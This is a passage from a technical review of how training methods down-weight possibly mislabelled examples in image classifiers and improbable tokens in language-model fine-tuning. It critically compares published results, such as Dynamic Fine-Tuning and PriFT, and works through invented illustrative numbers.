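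*An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) needs no reference set. It summarises each example's loss curve by six features, such as the average loss and the epoch with the steepest fall. It relies on the claim that the losses of correctly labelled examples "always present similar decreasing trends", which is doubtful for rare examples.

### Confidence that rises faster than any other

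A label's probability can rise steadily and still be low. In *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025), Pan, Wei and colleagues use this rise to rescue examples that other filters reject. For each class c other than the given label, they track the gap

d(t) = p(t) − probability of class c at epoch t

and keep the example if all of these gaps tend to grow. To decide whether a gap grows, they use the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of epochs and counts how often the later value is higher. Over 30 epochs there are 435 pairs, and at their significance level of 1%, the later value has to be higher in about 65% of them. The size of the gap plays no role, so a label can pass while another class is still far ahead.

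The method assumes that an example is more likely to have its true label than any other single label, and that the gradients of correctly labelled examples reinforce one another. Pan and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10N with 40% of the images mislabelled by people. Early in training, the combined gradient favoured the true class most strongly, even for trucks that people had labelled "automobile". Later in training, it favoured the wrong label.

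They add the rescued examples to those an existing method has selected. The table shows the results on CIFAR-100 for AUM and for a filter that fits two bell curves to the losses. Precision is the share of selected labels that are correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that the method selects.

| CIFAR-100, without / with the rescued examples (%) | Precision | Recall | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
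| Bell curves, 40% class-dependent noise | 98.6 / 96.5 | 63.8 / 82.1 | 65.3 / 68.8 |
| Bell curves, 40% human errors | 89.5 / 87.0 | 72.8 / 84.6 | 60.2 / 62.7 |
| AUM, 40% class-dependent noise | 86.3 / 88.8 | 72.0 / 76.7 | 61.3 / 63.8 |
| AUM, 40% human errors | 84.5 / 84.6 | 84.7 / 85.7 | 61.8 / 62.1 |

Judging by the figures for the bell-curve filter, roughly 90% of the additional labels kept by the rescue were correct under class-dependent noise, but only about three quarters were correct under human errors. The rescue still raised accuracy in both cases. With human errors it added little to AUM, probably because both methods use much the same information about how the given label compares with the others.

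### A rare example with no neighbours

All four signals depend on how the rest of the training set affects an example, so they are unreliable for an example that is the only one of its kind. Suppose two unusual photographs are labelled "dog", one of a dog and one of a cat, and the network represents both as equally similar to cats. Updates from the other images change the predictions for both photographs in the same way, and each photograph's own label raises its dog score by the same amount, so p follows the same curve for both throughout training.

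The two photographs must therefore have the same AUM, learning time, correlation with the reference and trend in confidence. Any other formula applied to their identical histories would also give them the same result. Much as with an image in Pleiss and colleagues' invented class, no other image supports the dog's label, so the dog's AUM is likely to fall below the cut-off.

Few real photographs are this isolated. A rare breed usually shares a snout or a posture with other dogs, and the signals can work to the extent that the network uses these shared features. A pretrained network may already have learned to recognise the breed. The feature-distance measure has a similar limit. George and colleagues mention using altered copies of images to help a network with hard examples for which it has too little data, but copies of an isolated mislabelled image all carry the same wrong label.

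Published tests provide little evidence about hard correct examples. Seedat and colleagues listed 18 measures of difficulty, including AUM, and found that none of the papers introducing them had tested how well the measures identify rare but valid examples. Yuan and colleagues could not test this for Late Stopping either, because there was no agreed definition of a hard correct example. Instead, they counted all the correct labels that the method kept, most of which belong to easy images.

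### Asking someone else

A second annotator can recognise an isolated dog because people know about dogs from outside the training set. How much the second label proves depends on whether the two annotators make the same mistakes. Let θ be the share of wrong labels among the suppressed examples, a the probability that the second annotator confirms a correct label, and s the probability that they repeat a wrong one. If the second annotator agrees with the given label, it is correct with probability

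(1 − θ)a / ((1 − θ)a + θs)

With θ = 0.5, a = 0.9 and s = 0.01, this is 99%. If annotators tend to share a confusion and s is 0.5, it is only 64%. Lim and colleagues found that crowd workers often labelled the same cluster of deer "horse". Another worker from the same crowd would add little evidence there, and an expert would add much more.

A stronger model is cheaper than an expert, but its mistakes may match those in the labels, and its disagreement with a label is weak evidence that the label is wrong. In Guo's ImageNet study, even the labels that every network failed to predict were often correct. Using such disagreement to choose which images a person should check is safer than overwriting the labels automatically.

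George and colleagues tested targeted relabelling on 19 text and tabular datasets with labels from imperfect rules. They used several detectors to rank the examples by how trustworthy their labels seemed, then gave the lowest-ranked 10% their true labels. On most datasets, this reduced the test loss more than correcting a random 10%. Relabelling also keeps rare examples in the training set. When they used the same detectors to filter out examples instead, the detectors tended to discard examples from minority classes more often than others. Filtering each class separately brought no consistent improvement.

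Filtering usually improved the model when George and colleagues chose the cut-off using trusted validation labels. When the validation labels were as noisy as the training labels, the best cut-off appeared to be zero in most cases, so filtering removed nothing. They conclude that filtering needs trusted data, but object that using such data only to choose settings seems wasteful when a model could learn from it directly. Their benchmark didn't test training on the trusted data.

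The strength of the objection depends on how many trusted labels there are and which examples they cover. In the earlier invented dataset with 5% of labels wrong, the cut-off flagged 985 of 10,000 examples, including 400 of the 500 mislabelled ones and 500 hard correct ones. Checking all 985 would correct four fifths of the errors and restore the 500 hard examples to full weight. Checking 985 random examples would find only about 49 errors, but the random sample would be representative and could serve as a test set, unlike the flagged examples. It is reasonable to set aside enough random examples to measure accuracy in each class and spend the remaining effort checking suppressed examples, all of which can then be used for training. If ten images are enough for the reference curve, as Qin and colleagues' results suggest, that signal would take very few examples away from training.

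### Auditing a training run

Three checks on a finished run can show whether down-weighting harmed a particular model, which none of the evidence above can predict. The first is to relabel a random sample of the suppressed examples, drawn separately from each class so that small classes are not missed. The annotators should see neither the given label nor the model's prediction, and the sample should include some unsuppressed examples to show how often the annotators disagree with ordinary labels. The second is to compare accuracy by class and subgroup with a cross-entropy run. The third is to add up the gradient weight that each class receives.

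Suppose a developer trains a network on 10,000 animal photographs using generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7 (all numbers here are invented). The developer counts an example as suppressed if its p is below 0.1. Below that value, this loss gives an example less than a fifth of the weight it would have under cross-entropy. Annotators relabel 100 suppressed images from each class. The test set has 200 images per class with verified labels.

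| Given label | Images | Suppressed | Wrong among 100 relabelled | Weight kept | Test accuracy, cross-entropy / robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6,000 | 450 | 80 | 58% | 88% / 93% |
| Dog | 3,500 | 350 | 60 | 51% | 86% / 90% |
| Fox | 500 | 200 | 15 | 23% | 74% / 59% |

Scaling the samples up to all the suppressed images gives estimates of 360 wrong labels among the cats, 210 among the dogs and 30 among the foxes. The total is 600 out of 1,000, so most suppressed labels are wrong, consistent with the third premise. But about 170 of the 200 suppressed foxes are labeled correctly. With a sample of 100, the share of wrong labels among the suppressed foxes is uncertain but very probably below 25%. By the inequality in the previous section, ignoring the suppressed foxes helps only if a wrong label does more than five times as much harm as a correct one does good. Ignoring the suppressed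 cats helps even if a wrong label does only a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good.

The weights indicate the same class. For simplicity, suppose every suppressed image has p = 0.05 and every other image has p = 0.9. The robust loss then gives them weights of 0.117 and 0.093, while cross-entropy gives 0.95 and 0.10. The total for the foxes is 200 × 0.117 + 300 × 0.093 = 51 under the robust loss, compared with 200 × 0.95 + 300 × 0.10 = 220 under cross-entropy. Their share of the weight of all classes falls from 11.9% under cross-entropy to 5.4% under the robust loss. The developer can calculate these totals at every epoch without new labels, so they can serve as an early warning. The relabelling is still necessary because the totals cannot show whether the lost weight came from correct labels.

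The robust loss raises overall accuracy from 86.6% to 90.3% if the classes are as common in use as in the training set, but lowers it from 82.7% to 80.7% if all three classes count equally. The network trained with the robust loss recognises 30 fewer of the 200 fox images in the test set than the network trained with cross-entropy. Chance is unlikely to produce a drop this large, although the developer should repeat both runs with different random starting points. White foxes account for 20 of the 30 lost images. Of the 40 white foxes in the test set, the cross-entropy network recognises 24 and the robust one 4.

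The developer could have the other 100 suppressed foxes relabelled and correct the wrong labels. They could then train again with the ordinary cross-entropy weight for all the confirmed foxes, while keeping the robust loss for cats and dogs. The developer found the white foxes because the test set contained 40 of them. If the training set also held a single photograph of a much rarer fox, the test set would probably contain none, and the developer could learn that the label was right only if an annotator happened to check that photograph.

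## Down-weighting improbable tokens when fine-tuning language models

Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model further on demonstrations, such as maths problems with worked solutions. The model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) of the solution from the problem and the solution's earlier tokens. Each token is therefore a separate training example, with the preceding text as the input and the token in the demonstration as the given label. The standard loss is the sum of the cross-entropies of these examples.

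Unlike a new image classifier, a pretrained language model can already predict many of the target tokens before fine-tuning. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured an average token probability p of about 0.8 on maths solutions at this stage. A model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would start at about 0.00001. Pretraining has in effect already provided the warm-up that many robust losses need, at least in domains that the pretraining data covered well.

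Text also allows more than one good continuation. Suppose a model gives a p of 0.02 to each of these tokens (the numbers are invented, and each word or number counts as one token):

- A solution contains "7 × 8 = 54", and the model gives 56 a probability of 0.98.
- A demonstration names Astana as the capital of Kazakhstan, and the model gives 0.98 to Nur-Sultan, the city's official name from 2019 to 2022.
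- A solution begins with "Observe", and the model considers fifty opening words equally likely.

The number 54 is an error, "Astana" is new information that fine-tuning should teach, and "Observe" is an arbitrary choice of wording. A rule based only on p gives all three the same weight.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning is training with absolute error

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, proposed Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies each token's cross-entropy by the token's current probability p. Training treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient, so the slope of the loss with respect to p is p × (−1/p) = −1. Absolute error, 1 − p, has the same slope, so the two losses have the same gradient, and a token's gradient weight is p(1 − p). If training also differentiated the multiplier, the loss would be the "blurry" loss with γ = 1, which pushes the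 probability of every token below p = 0.37 further down.

Wu and colleagues base their argument on reinforcement learning rather than wrong labels. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own outputs and a reward determines how strongly training reinforces each one. Suppose the model samples the next token from its own probabilities and receives a reward of 1 if the token matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise. It matches with probability p, and training increases log p after each match, so the average gradient is p times the gradient of log p, as in Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Cross-entropy gives the same average gradient as this setup would with a reward of 1/p for a match. They argue that this reward is badly designed, because it becomes very large for tokens the model almost never produces, and that it makes training unstable and causes overfitting.

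The correspondence is exact, but it doesn't show that the reward of 1/p is a mistake. A model samples a token with p = 0.01 about once in a hundred attempts and then receives a reward of 100, so the average update is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient, which never exceeds 1 for any score. The argument also depends on the assumption that fine-tuning should resemble reinforcement learning. With a fixed reward, reinforcement learning barely teaches a model to do things it almost never does by itself. Demonstrations are useful partly because they can teach those things.

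Wu and colleagues found that Dynamic Fine-Tuning produced large gains in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model pretrained extensively on mathematics, on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average accuracy on five sets of maths problems was 21.3% before fine-tuning, 23.6% after training with cross-entropy and 37.2% after Dynamic Fine-Tuning. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, cross-entropy raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, but Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered it to 30.1%. They explain that weighting each token's loss by its probability p reinforces the model's existing predictions, which hinders it from learning new facts.

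The method also has to weight each token separately. When Wu and colleagues multiplied a whole solution's loss by its probability, a smaller model's accuracy did not improve (15.8%, compared with 15.9% before training). The probability of a solution is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, so it is practically zero even when the model gives most of the tokens a high probability.

### Strong and weak expectations

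Li and colleagues tested the same loss, which they write as −p, in domains that models know to very different degrees. They used 67,000 worked solutions for mathematics and 23,000 questions with reasoning for medicine. For an unfamiliar task, they generated 40,000 figfont puzzles for training and 20,000 for testing. In these puzzles, the model has to read text drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five tests for maths and ten for medicine. A puzzle answer counts only if it matches exactly.

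| Domain and model | Average p before training | Before training | Cross-entropy | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |
| Puzzles, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

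In mathematics, they also tried cross-entropy without the tokens below p = 0.2, the piecewise-zero loss from image classification. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.2% with this loss, slightly more than with −p. In medicine, they consider cross-entropy and −p tied, although cross-entropy was ahead for three of the four models, by at most 1.7 points.

On the puzzles, training with the −p loss lowered the similarity between Qwen2.5-7B's answers and the correct ones from 44.9 to 10.2 on a scale from 0 to 100, while cross-entropy raised it to 82.5. For the three other models trained on the puzzles, the average p started at about 0.01, and none exceeded 1.3% exact matches even with cross-entropy. One likely reason the −p loss failed is that it raises p slowly when p is low.

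The pattern held in other domains. In programming, which the tested model knew well, −p reached 77.8% and cross-entropy 74.7%. In seven languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Nepali, cross-entropy raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's score from 7.1% to 16.1%, while −p also raised it, but only to 11.5%.

Li and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on general instructions. A judge preferred the −p model's answers in 41% of cases at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 57% at 14 billion. They attribute the trend to the stronger priors of larger models. But they also reduced the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the smallest model to 10⁻⁶ for the largest, and the batch size from 8 to 2, so size was not the only difference.

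### Which tokens made the difference in mathematics

To find out which tokens harmed training, Li and colleagues ranked all tokens in the maths solutions by their probability p before fine-tuning, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on different parts of the ranking. Most of the damage from cross-entropy came from the least probable 10% of tokens. Every loss they tested worked best when they trained on only the most probable 10%. They conclude that improbable tokens act mainly as noise for a strong model.

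The second finding also fits another explanation. Since p averages 0.8, the most probable 10% of tokens must have a p close to 1, so the model already predicts them almost perfectly and can learn hardly any new mathematics from them. If training on them raises accuracy so much, the model probably had the necessary knowledge and became better at using it, for instance by making fewer random slips or writing its answers in the expected form.

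Li and colleagues then varied the constant α in the loss (1 − p^α)/α, which is generalized cross-entropy with α in place of q. They tried values from 0.1, which is close to cross-entropy, to 10, where the weight peaks at p = 0.91. In mathematics, accuracy rose until α was about 1 and then stayed level. On the puzzles, accuracy was highest at 0.1 and fell quickly as α approached 1.

They also measured the average p of the training tokens after fine-tuning, which is the quantity that minimising −p maximises. In mathematics, the −p loss achieved a higher average than cross-entropy. On the puzzles it achieved a lower one, which means that training got stuck rather than finding a different but equally good solution.

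### What the theorem assumes

Li and colleagues support their findings with a theorem that compares how quickly, at the first instant of training, two losses raise the probability that a token sampled from the model is the true one. The theorem assumes that the weak model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. For the strong model, it assumes that the probabilities of the true token and the given token add up to at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases, and that enough of these sums lie between 0.55 and 0.95 to leave room for improvement. It further assumes that each text has exactly one true next token, and that training can move every score independently and equally easily.

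For the weak model, cross-entropy, which has the larger push, does better unless nearly all the given tokens are wrong. For the strong model, the proof that −p does better requires the share of wrong given tokens to exceed a certain level. This is because cross-entropy's larger push always helps more when the given token is the true one, so −p can do better only on the wrong tokens. The theorem therefore assumes that the demonstrations contain enough wrong tokens and is not evidence that they do. It also excludes cases where the choice of wording is arbitrary, since it allows only one true token.

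The full version of the theorem has a further condition, which the two losses in the experiments don't meet. Both losses have a factor of 1 − p in their gradient weight. The other factor is 1 for cross-entropy and p for the −p loss, a difference of 1 − p. The theorem requires this difference to stay below a constant c for p up to 0.55 and above a constant d for p between 0.55 and 0.95, with c smaller than 10d. The difference approaches 1 at low p, so c must be at least 1. But it is only 0.05 at p = 0.95, so d can be at most 0.05 and c must be below 0.5. Li and colleagues present −p and cross-entropy as an example of their theorem, but the part about strong models does not cover this pair.

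### Entropy as a second signal

Several methods keep the idea of Dynamic Fine-Tuning but change the weight. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, summarise the rules of many of them:

- ProFit drops every token whose p is below a threshold and gives the others full weight.
- Token-adaptive reweighting uses p^(1/τ) as the multiplier, where τ is a constant, but never goes below a fixed minimum.
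- Anchored fine-tuning multiplies by p and adds a penalty that grows as the model's predictions move away from those of the pretrained model.
- Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning ignores p and multiplies by the entropy of the model's prediction, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

A minimum weight helps tokens with low p become probable faster. With a minimum of 0.1, a token keeps at least a tenth of its cross-entropy gradient, however improbable it is. The anchor limits how far the model can drift, but it doesn't help the model learn an improbable token that is worth learning, and it may even hold that token near its original p.

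Of these signals, only entropy can distinguish between tokens with the same p. It is minus the sum of each token's probability times the logarithm of that probability. When the model assigns 0.98 to 56 and 0.02 to 54, the entropy is 0.10. When it assigns 0.02 to each of fifty opening words, the entropy is log 50, or 3.91. Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning computes the entropy over only the K most probable tokens and divides it by its maximum, log K, to get the multiplier. With K = 50, the multiplier is 0.025 for the number and 1 for the opening word.

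*PriFT* itself includes a rule with a similar effect, called PriFT-mass. For each token, the rule adds up the probabilities of all tokens to which the pretrained model assigns the same or a lower probability, and keeps the token if the sum is at least 0.5. It drops the number 54, whose sum is 0.02, and keeps "Observe", whose sum is 1.

*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same signal. Its method, RankTuner, compares the given token's rank among all candidates with the expected rank of a token sampled from the model. The number 54 has rank 2, which is lower in the ranking than the expected 1.02, so its multiplier rises to 1.28. "Observe" is one of fifty equally likely candidates. If it ranks in the middle, it matches the expected rank of 25.5 and its multiplier is 1.

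| Multiplier of the cross-entropy at p = 0.02 | "54" or "Astana", one rival at 0.98 | "Observe", fifty equal candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 1 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| ProFit, threshold above 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Token-adaptive, τ = 1, minimum 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Entropy-adaptive, K = 50 | 0.025 | 1 |
| PriFT-mass | 0 | 1 |
| RankTuner | 1.28 | 1 |

When the model confidently disagrees with a demonstration, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning treats the demonstration as probably wrong, and RankTuner treats the model as probably wrong. Entropy separates arbitrary wording from both kinds of error, but it can't distinguish an error in the demonstration from an error in the model. For example, 54 and "Astana" have the same p and entropy, but 54 is wrong and "Astana" is what the model should learn.

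High-entropy tokens aren't always useful either. Yu and colleagues point out that filler such as "umm" also occurs where many continuations are possible. They inserted noise into demonstrations and measured how much of it fell among the 10% of tokens that each signal ranked highest. The share was 55% for entropy, 40% for p and 26% for RankTuner's combination. A random ranking would have put 10% of the noise there, so all three signals selected noise more often than chance, RankTuner's combination the least.

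### Repeated weighting by p concentrates probability

Dynamic Fine-Tuning updates its token weights as the model changes. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each round of training fully minimises the weighted loss before the weights are recomputed, the most common continuation eventually receives all the probability. After each round, a token's new probability is proportional to its current probability times its share of the demonstrations, so the shares multiply from round to round.

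For example, suppose 60% of demonstrations continue a certain text with "so" and 40% with "hence", and the model starts at 50% for each. The probability of "so" rises to 60% after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. Cross-entropy would leave it at 60%. Absolute error favored the majority in the same way in the group of photographs where 80% had the same label, but here neither word is wrong.

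The proof assumes that every round reaches its optimum, so a continuation that is common in the demonstrations can become the most probable one from any starting probability above zero. Real training takes small steps, and the puzzles show that it can fail to learn tokens that are common but initially improbable. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues tracked individual tokens of medical answers during Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Tokens that the pretrained model had ranked high moved towards a probability of 1, and those it had ranked lowest moved towards 0. In practice, the model's initial preference can therefore matter as much as the frequencies in the data.

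*PriFT* computes p once, with the pretrained model, and keeps those weights throughout training. This stops the spiral but still biases the model towards its pretrained probabilities. Hu and colleagues show that a token's optimal probability is then proportional to its share in the demonstrations times its pretrained probability. In the example, "so" stays at 60%. But if the pretrained model had given "so" only 20% and "hence" 80%, "so" would end at 27%, although most demonstrations use it.

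Hu and colleagues weight each token by the probability that the frozen pretrained model gives it after seeing the correct final answer. By Bayes' rule, this equals the ordinary pretrained p multiplied by the factor by which the token raises the probability of that answer. If a demonstration's checked answer is "Astana", the frozen model will presumably give that token a high weight, whereas 54 gains nothing from an answer that depends on 56. The method can separate these two cases, which entropy does not distinguish, but only when somebody has verified the answer, because a wrong answer would receive the same support.

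Sharpening affects how many different solutions a model can find. A common-sense test is to sample several solutions to each problem and count the problem as solved if any is correct. In tests by Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 64.1% of problems within 16 attempts before fine-tuning, 55.5% after cross-entropy and 53.9% after Dynamic Fine-Tuning, even though Dynamic Fine-Tuning's average single-attempt accuracy was 12 points higher than cross-entropy's. When the token weights came from the frozen model, it solved 68.6% within 16 attempts.

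This loss of variety matters if reinforcement learning follows, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions that the model still produces. For Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, it added 19.5 points to the cross-entropy version and 3.3 points to the Dynamic Fine-Tuning version, so the cross-entropy version finished ahead, at 42.7% against 39.6%. For a smaller maths model, the Dynamic Fine-Tuning version stayed ahead, at 35.2% against 32.2%.

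### Weights cannot reverse what a model has learned

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, criticise all these weights for never being negative. A multiplier of zero stops further training on 54, but it does not undo what the model has already learned from that token. They limit this claim to the token's own loss. Other demonstrations that contain "7 × 8 = 56" still lower the probability of 54. A loss can use negative weights, as the blurry loss does, but it would then lower the probability of "Astana" as well.

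Their alternative, SCALE, corrects the model after training. It first fine-tunes a small set of additional parameters with ordinary cross-entropy and freezes them. It then learns multipliers that scale the change these parameters make at each token and in each part of the network. A multiplier of 1 leaves the change as it is, 0 removes it, a negative value reverses it, and a value above 1 amplifies it.

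SCALE chooses the multipliers by minimising the entropy of the model's predictions, without using the given tokens again. This works if changes that make the model more certain also make it more accurate. Li, He and colleagues show in a simple two-option model that this holds when the model already favours the correct option. When it favours the wrong one, minimising entropy strengthens the error.

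The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the experiments that accompanied *PriFT*, Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning and SCALE. The figures are average accuracy over five maths tests and, after the slash, the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 or 8 attempts. The experiments used different settings, so only figures within a column are comparable.

| Accuracy (%) | PriFT, average / any of 16 | Self-Privileged, average / any of 8 | SCALE, average |
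|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 21.0 / 64.1 | 33.7 / 61.1 | 10.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 23.5 / 55.5 | 33.9 / 57.5 | 21.9 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 35.9 / 53.9 | 35.9 / 49.8 | 37.5 |
| ProFit | not tested | not tested | 34.4 |
| Entropy-adaptive | 23.1 / 56.8 | not tested | 22.7 |
| Token-adaptive | 36.7 / 58.1 | 31.8 / 55.0 | 35.8 |
| Anchored | 35.9 / 60.9 | 36.5 / 56.0 | not tested |
| Weights from frozen model | 39.7 / 68.6 | 38.7 / 59.8 | not tested |
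| Self-Privileged | not tested | 42.7 / 64.7 | not tested |
| SCALE | not tested | not tested | 43.6 |

The figure for SCALE is too favourable because Li, He and colleagues tried 42 ranges for the multipliers and reported the one that scored best on the test problems. Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning suppresses tokens where the model confidently predicts a different one, but keeps those where it is uncertain. It scored close to cross-entropy in both comparisons, so it brought almost none of the gain that weighting by p did.

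In programming, however, cross-entropy did slightly better than Dynamic Fine-Tuning. In the SCALE experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 43.2% with cross-entropy and 42.2% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had already learned to follow instructions, and its accuracy fell from 51.8% to 43.9% with cross-entropy and to 42.2% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. When the token weights came from the frozen model, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3%.

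### Whether the suppressed tokens were wrong

The large gains in mathematics would support the third premise only if they came from ignoring wrong tokens. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens that still had the lowest p after Dynamic Fine-Tuning were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. These are more likely to be arbitrary choices than errors.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning also improved accuracy on data with few obvious errors. In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on its own solutions, keeping only those with a correct final answer. Cross-entropy gave 24.0% accuracy, and Dynamic Fine-Tuning gave 35.4%. On solutions from a stronger model, also with verified answers, accuracy was 29.2% and 38.2%, respectively. A solution with a correct answer can still contain a faulty step, but it is hard to attribute the eleven-point gain in the first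 comparison to wrong tokens, because the model wrote those solutions itself and they reached the correct answer.

Sharpening is another possible explanation, because of how the tests sampled answers. Both Wu and colleagues and Li, Qiu and colleagues sampled mathematics answers at a temperature of 1, so the model picked each token with exactly the probability it assigned. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens, and at each one the model has a 1% chance of picking something that ruins the solution. It would complete fewer than 1% of solutions without such an error. If sharpening reduced the risk to 0.1% per token, it would complete 61%, even if the model had learned no mathematics.

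Hu and colleagues tested at a temperature of 0.7 and sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 80% of the probability. This removes many such slips, regardless of which loss the model was trained with. With this sampling, Dynamic Fine-Tuning scored 2 points higher than cross-entropy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 12 to 14 points higher in the experiments by Wu, by Li and Qiu, and by Wang and Salzmann with their colleagues. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 33.7%, while it scored 20% to 21% in the other experiments. Hu and colleagues also trained on fewer examples and at a lower learning rate, so sampling may not explain the whole difference.

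The same problem affects the comparison between domains. In the medical and puzzle tests, Li, Qiu and colleagues always took the most probable token, so there were no random slips for sharpening to prevent. This difference, as well as the models' weaker knowledge, may explain why the −p loss lost part of its advantage outside mathematics. But it does not explain why the loss failed completely on the puzzles.

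A method can also outperform cross-entropy only because it does less harm. Hu and colleagues measured 42.7% for Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning, 36.4% after fine-tuning with cross-entropy and 42.1% after Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Dynamic Fine-Tuning scored 5.7 points higher than cross-entropy, but slightly lower than the model without any fine-tuning.

In other domains, the improbable tokens were clearly worth learning. Cross-entropy raised accuracy on Natural Questions by five points, which would be very unlikely if most of those tokens had been wrong. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues trained an older model on 10,000 medical questions, using only half of the tokens each time. Training on the more probable half lowered accuracy on medical tests from 31.4% to 27.3%, while training on the less probable half raised it to 33.8%, slightly above the 33.4% from training on all tokens. When they used the pretrained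 model's p to divide the tokens, the less probable half again gave higher accuracy, 35.7% compared with 30.6%.

Only one of these experiments used tokens known to be wrong. Li, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which it already scored 82%. With the original labels, the model reached 95.0% when trained with cross-entropy and 93.4% with −p. When they corrupted some of the labels, its score fell to 27.0% with cross-entropy but was still 91.6% with −p. Results were similar for a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 27.2% with cross-entropy and 85.0% with −p after training on corrupted labels.

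This is strong evidence for the first premise, that the −p loss can protect a knowledgeable model from wrong labels. But Li, Qiu and colleagues say only that the corruption was small, and 27% is close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. A few errors spread evenly over the wrong answers would not normally erase what a model knew before training, so the result probably depends on how many labels they changed and in what pattern.
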